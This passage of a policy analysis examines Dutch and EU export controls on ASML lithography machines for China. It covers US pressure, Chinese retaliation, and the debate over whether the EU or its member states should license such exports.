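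Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported the Dutch when EU trade ministers met in Brussels on 30 November, according to *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), a summary of Politico's reporting by the Chinese state agency Xinhua. Germany has its own stake because two of ASML's main suppliers, Zeiss and Trumpf, are German. The EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed" and offered closer coordination on an equal footing. Several ministers raised the matter with the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, who took part by video. The bill was still before Congress on 4 December.

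Euronews' *EU tells Washington not to impose its China chip restrictions on Europe* (2026) reports that Šefčovič also defended the EU's controls as "effective", with "no leakage". That is a reasonable answer to a charge of smuggling or lax enforcement, but not to CNAS or Fedasiuk and Torres, who mostly object to sales and servicing that European rules allow. A control can work exactly as intended and still leave China with enough equipment to make 7-nanometre chips.

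Ghiretti's 2023 warning about unilateral measures supports the European position on procedure. Her case for country-agnostic rules is less useful for deciding whether the Dutch should permit the remaining sales, since they could approve all of them or none under such rules.

### Chinese retaliation

*Beijing envoy warns Dutch of retaliation for chip curbs*, by Bermingham, reports that China's ambassador to the Netherlands, Tan Jian, said the Dutch restrictions would "not be without consequences". Yet China's early response was mild. ECFR contrasts it with the reaction to the American controls of October 2022, when Beijing brought a WTO case, targeted several American companies and pressed its own firms to drop foreign suppliers. According to the Centre for European Reform's *Can the EU hold back the great tech decoupling?* (2024), retaliation over chip controls was still limited by May 2024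 to measures such as requiring export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics.

This fits Ghiretti's claim that addressing issue areas rather than singling out China avoids needless escalation, but does not prove it. The Dutch controls were narrower than the American ones, and China had good reason not to antagonise a country whose machines it was buying as fast as it could. Beijing could also tell that the controls were aimed at China, despite their neutral wording. When the Dutch took over licensing of the two older models in 2024, China's commerce ministry expressed "dissatisfaction" and accused the United States of coercing other countries.

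Ghiretti returned to Chinese pressure in a study for RAND. Ghiretti, Taylor and Ellis (2025), in *China's Economic Deterrence Playbook*, argue that China has no formal doctrine of economic deterrence but does have an effective system for discouraging others from coercing it. They identify five elements:

- resilience in critical sectors;
- ties that make other countries depend on China;
- retaliatory measures ready for use, including the Export Control Law;
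- a record of carrying out threats;
- a domestic population prepared for economic shocks.

The study distinguishes three ways of deterring an opponent: persuading it that an attack would fail (denial), that attacking would damage its own interests (entanglement), or that it would face retaliation (punishment). According to the study, China is moving towards "deterrence by dependence", in which other countries hold back because they need China more than China needs them. The study finds Europe short of strategic coherence, collaboration and credibility, and recommends a more collective approach that draws on its regulatory power, innovation and economic ties.

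A European government cannot avoid pressure from Beijing just by leaving China's name out of a rule. In April 2025 Beijing answered American tariffs with controls on rare earth elements such as samarium and terbium, which disrupted supply chains around the world and exposed Europe to a dispute it had not started. Arcesati and Gunter, in *China’s multi-purpose export controls raise pressure on Europe to derisk*, describe China's shift from controlling a narrow set of items to targeting whole sectors.

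Chinese retaliation is also often about issues other than chips. In January 2026 China restricted dual-use exports to Japan. Gong (2026) notes in *China's Use of Economic Punishment* that many observers saw this as punishment for the Japanese prime minister's remarks about Taiwan. In July 2026 China listed 14 EU entities in response to EU sanctions on Russia. Neither episode counts as a consequence of controlling lithography machines, but both show that Beijing is willing to use trade against governments that displease it.

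The RAND study's reasoning also works in reverse, although Ghiretti has not applied it to ASML. Chinese factories depend on Dutch machines and servicing, so the Netherlands has a form of deterrence by dependence too. Case-by-case licensing preserves this leverage because the Dutch can threaten to refuse more applications. The ban in the MATCH Act would use up much of it at once, and Washington would choose when. But the leverage will not last indefinitely, because it weakens as China stockpiles machines and improves its own equipment.

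## Should the EU or its member states decide?

The Dutch government decides who may buy ASML's machines, but the rest of the EU shares the consequences. If China challenged the Dutch rules at the WTO, the Commission would have to defend them, because the EU has a single trade policy. Chinese retaliation can also affect other member states. ECFR recounts in its 2023 paper that after Taiwan opened a representative office in Lithuania in 2021, China cut off trade with Lithuania and threatened companies elsewhere in the EU that used Lithuanian products, including German carmakers.

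How well a national control works also depends on what neighbouring countries do. Tobias Gehrke and Julian Ringhof, who wrote the ECFR paper, pointed out that the law would not stop the German companies Zeiss and Trumpf from selling China the optics and lasers they make for ASML's machines, and that such sales would over time erode the lead the Dutch controls were meant to protect.

Member states also face pressure from outside the EU. In October 2023, weeks after the Dutch rules took effect, the US extended its own controls to ASML's NXT:1970i and 1980i machines. Bora and Rueda (2025), in a brief for the Centre for Security, Diplomacy and Strategy (CSDS) in Brussels, explain that US rules normally applied to a foreign product only if it had at least 25 percent American content. ASML's machines had less, so the Commerce Department lowered the threshold to zero. According to IEP Bocconi's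 *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip*, the US government had also brought its support for Ukraine into its talks with the Dutch, who could not expect much help from the EU.

A joint decision protects the Dutch from pressure only if the other member states are willing to resist it too. If the threat concerns Ukraine, several of them have more to fear from it than the Netherlands does, so 27 governments may not be harder to press than one.

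### Ghiretti's proposals

In 2023, Ghiretti thought the EU's problem was organisation more than legal powers. She found its economic security work "scattered amongst different agencies". The Commission's trade department led much of it, but no one was responsible for coordinating it all. The United States had more money but also split the work between the Commerce Department, the Treasury and others. Japan was furthest ahead. It had appointed a minister for economic security, who represents an agenda shaped by several ministries and the National Security Council. South Korea had a committee under the deputy prime minister and a think tank inside the foreign ministry.

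Ghiretti recommends that governments start with a single point of contact and later build an agency that employs economists, security officials and people who know both fields. For the EU, she proposes a dedicated unit in the Commission, whose head would coordinate within the Union. She also wants the EU to help set up her multilateral framework for transatlantic and Indo-Pacific partners. It would include smaller ventures such as the Mineral Security Partnership, in which the United States, the Commission and a group of allies try to secure supplies of critical materials.

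Coordination of this kind would leave the power to license exports with the member states. The head of such a unit might have learned early about the Dutch plans, asked the German government what it intended to do about Zeiss and Trumpf, and told US officials where the other governments stood. But the unit could not have refused a licence or made Germany adopt the Dutch list. Ghiretti does not appear to have proposed transferring licensing power to the EU in her published work. Her 2025 call for more powers for Brussels was about economic statecraft broadly and is too general to count as such a proposal.

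Her approach is attractive because the Commission could create a unit without asking member states to give anything up. This also weakens it, since governments could still tell the unit little and ignore its advice. ECFR's *No brain, no brawn* later made a similar proposal for a network-based EU body. It attributes the loopholes in Europe's economic tools to the EU designing them while national governments carry them out.

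### The rival proposals

Tordoir and Meyers (2024), writing for the Centre for European Reform, go much further than Ghiretti. In *It's up to the EU to hold back the great tech decoupling*, they want governments to hand export controls over to the EU. Their best argument is that the US is pressing for controls beyond the Netherlands. To copy ASML's machines, China would have to reproduce a supply chain with about 5,000 direct suppliers, so the US was already seeking controls on Zeiss, Trumpf and the chemical company BASF. Germany was negotiating over these with little EU involvement. If the EU decided, it would have to work out what its interests were, and the US would find it harder to pressure one government at a time. Companies might dislike the result, but they would at least get consistent rules.

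Tordoir and Meyers admit that other governments may care more about relations with Washington than about Europe's strengths in chips. They answer that ASML's supply chain runs across Europe, so the whole continent has a stake in its success. This argument is convincing for Germany, but less so for a country with few suppliers and a strong need for American protection. Under majority voting, a group of such countries could impose a stricter policy on the Dutch than the Dutch wanted.

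Tordoir and Meyers also hoped that a united EU could persuade Washington to join a club of allies with guaranteed access to one another's chip technology and an agreed limit on controls. They thought the club could survive a second Trump presidency because so many of its members would control essential parts of the supply chain. With the MATCH Act before Congress, that looks optimistic. Meyers still argues for unity, however. In CERRE's *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (2026), Meyers and Antonio Calcara argue that a more unified approach to export controls would help Europe turn its leading firms and research centres into geopolitical influence.

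Gehrke and Ringhof would leave the decision with member states but change how they reach it. In the ECFR paper, they rejected an immediate rewrite of the dual-use regulation because governments had only just agreed on the last one and were unlikely to give up more power soon. They preferred a joint risk framework, similar to the EU's framework for 5G network security. Governments would agree on what "public security" means, and any state planning a control would explain the control's likely economic and political effects to the others, who could add to the analysis.

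The definition matters because the Dutch had already broadened it. According to Gehrke and Ringhof, the government gave three reasons for the lithography controls: to keep Dutch goods out of undesirable military uses, to prevent long-term strategic dependencies and to maintain Dutch technological leadership. Only the first is a traditional ground for export controls. If each member state decides how much economic reasons count, companies will face 27 definitions of public security. Gehrke and Ringhof want the EU to set its own limits, which would allow controls for economic security but not for holding back another country's technological progress. A Dutch minister could then tell Washington that a request went beyond what Europe had agreed, but could still accept the request because the framework would not be binding.

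For a few cases they wanted a stronger tool. A member state or the Commission could propose controlling exports of an item to a particular destination, the Commission would lead an analysis, and the Council could impose the control across the EU by qualified majority. This would take power from individual governments, since any that were outvoted would have to comply. It would also depart from the country-agnostic approach that Ghiretti defends.

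The EU can make such changes only if its treaties allow them. Poli (2023), in *Reinforcing Europe's Technological Sovereignty Through Trade Measures*, argues that the EU and its members can strengthen Europe's position in semiconductors with the powers they already share. Two 1995 judgments of the European Court of Justice, *Werner* and *Leifer*, support this view. The court held that restrictions on dual-use exports belong to the common commercial policy, even when their purpose is foreign policy or security. Trade policy is an exclusive EU power, so the EU probably has more room to legislate on export controls than it has used. The main obstacle is political, because member states insisted on keeping licensing national when they negotiated the 2021 regulation.

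They have practical reasons for doing so, as well as prestige. National officials can respond quickly when a technology or a threat changes, and they answer to the voters whose jobs are at stake. Calcara and Doppen (2026), in another CSDS brief, describe a trade-off between the predictable rules companies want and the flexibility to act fast on intelligence. They recommend common procedures with some targeted discretion. SIEPS (2026), a Swedish institute for European policy studies, expects economic security to intensify the tensions in EU governance, because 27 states that all want to keep control of security must make decisions jointly.

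France and Germany have been especially firm. Bora and Rueda quote their defence ministers as saying that the Commission "has no role to play" in export controls. But the two countries prefer ad hoc arrangements partly because of joint weapons projects such as the Future Combat Air System, so the remark is weaker evidence of how they would vote on chip equipment.

The chip industry is more open to a European role. SEMI Europe, which represents makers of chip equipment and materials, wants governments to use export controls only as a last resort, but it also wants the EU to take a common position. Bora and Rueda list ASML among the companies willing to accept reform. A company under pressure from two great powers has good reason to prefer one European policy to private talks between the US and Dutch governments, as long as that policy is not stricter.

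### What the EU has changed

On 10 March 2023, two days after the Dutch announced their plans in a letter to parliament, the EU trade commissioner, Valdis Dombrovskis, said that export controls were a national decision but that it was possible to bring this one to EU level. He told reporters that the Dutch were interested, and that there would be talks with other countries that had advanced chip manufacturing about applying the controls more broadly, according to Euronews (2023). But the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, said, "It is a national competence," according to CEPA's *Netherlands Joins the US Anti-China Tech Chorus*. Authority stayed with the member states, and the two positions are compatible if the Dutch wanted other countries to adopt the same restrictions while each kept its own licensing.

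Ten months later, the European Commission's *White Paper on Export Controls* (2024) explained why voluntary copying of national lists was working badly. A government did not have to consult anyone before adopting a list, and afterwards it could not tell whether others had followed. Most member states applied, or planned to apply, the published lists by notifying individual exporters in private, which takes a lot of work and can miss companies. Some had no legal basis for adopting a national list. The white paper also noted that member states do not agree on a common position before meetings of the international regimes, even though the regimes' decisions end up in EU law.

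The Commission made four proposals:

- add to Annex I, the common EU list, the items that Russia and others had blocked in the international regimes;
- create a forum where senior officials could discuss export controls;
- recommend that governments notify one another and the Commission before adopting a national list;
- evaluate the dual-use regulation by early 2025, instead of between 2026 and 2028.

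Only the first would give the EU more control over exports. The white paper left open whether the EU needed a faster way to introduce common controls that the regimes had not agreed. Member states were comfortable with the package. The Council of the EU largely endorsed it four months later, according to its *European economic security*.

The recommendation on national lists followed in April 2025. According to the European Commission's *EU bolsters economic security with Recommendation on export controls* (2025), it sets out how governments can share information on planned controls and align their lists with EU and multilateral standards. This improves coordination, but governments can still act alone.

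The 2025 update of Annex I, which the Commission adopted on 8 September and which took effect on 15 November, went further. For the items it added, it replaced voluntary copying with a rule that the European Commission's *EU list of dual use items* (2025) describes as "directly applicable in all Member States". A German exporter of a listed lithography machine now needs a licence whether or not German officials have sent a notice, and the Dutch can no longer drop the requirement for those machines on their own.

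This gave the EU some power over the list, but only for items that member states had already endorsed, and member states kept their power over licences. Van Gerven (2025) reported in *EU centralizes export controls, easing pressure on Dutch tech firms* that Brussels would also take over licensing and enforcement, which was wrong or at least premature. Dutch authorities still handle the applications, and in June 2026 the European Commission (2026) still referred to "national licensing decisions".

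The distinction matters for the Dutch because American demands are often about licences. With a common list, the Dutch government can say that all of Europe controls a machine. The list helps them less when the US government wants them to refuse every Chinese application for that machine, because the Dutch still make that decision themselves.

The economic security doctrine of December 2025 left this division in place. In *Strengthening EU economic security* (2025), the European Commission warned that member states were applying and enforcing dual-use controls in increasingly different ways. In response, it promised to evaluate the regulation and to "continue exploring" with governments how to adopt European controls on emerging technologies. CSIS's *Unveiling the European Union's Major Economic Security Update* calls the doctrine "still a coordination effort, not a legal text", and attributes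 this to the EU treaties, which leave national security to member states.

Its coordination measures come close to what Ghiretti had asked for. The Commission recommended that each country appoint a senior national economic security adviser to coordinate across government, and said it would bring the advisers together regularly. It also planned an information hub and a secure system for exchanging classified information, including on transactions of concern. Its trade department had by then become the Directorate-General for Trade and Economic Security. This does not show that Ghiretti's report influenced the Commission, but governments evidently found her kind of reform easier to accept than the one Tordoir and Meyers wanted.

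The Commission updated Annex I again in September 2026. The additions include advanced computing chips, equipment for inspecting the masks used in EUV lithography, and machines that clean single wafers, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). Some again rest on commitments that member states accepted within the Wassenaar Arrangement beyond its formal decisions. The EU therefore seems to have found a repeatable way around a Russian veto, at least when its own members agree.

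The white paper called for the evaluation by early 2025, but it began in mid-2026, which was still within the original timetable. The public consultation opened in July and closed on 15 October. The Commission said that the rules might have to change to deal with new security threats and reduce the burden on companies, according to MLex's *European Commission seeks feedback on dual-use export controls* (2026). The Commission does not appear to have proposed moving licensing to Brussels. If it did so in 2027 and negotiations took about five years, as they did for the last revision of the regulation, a new system would arrive in about 2032.
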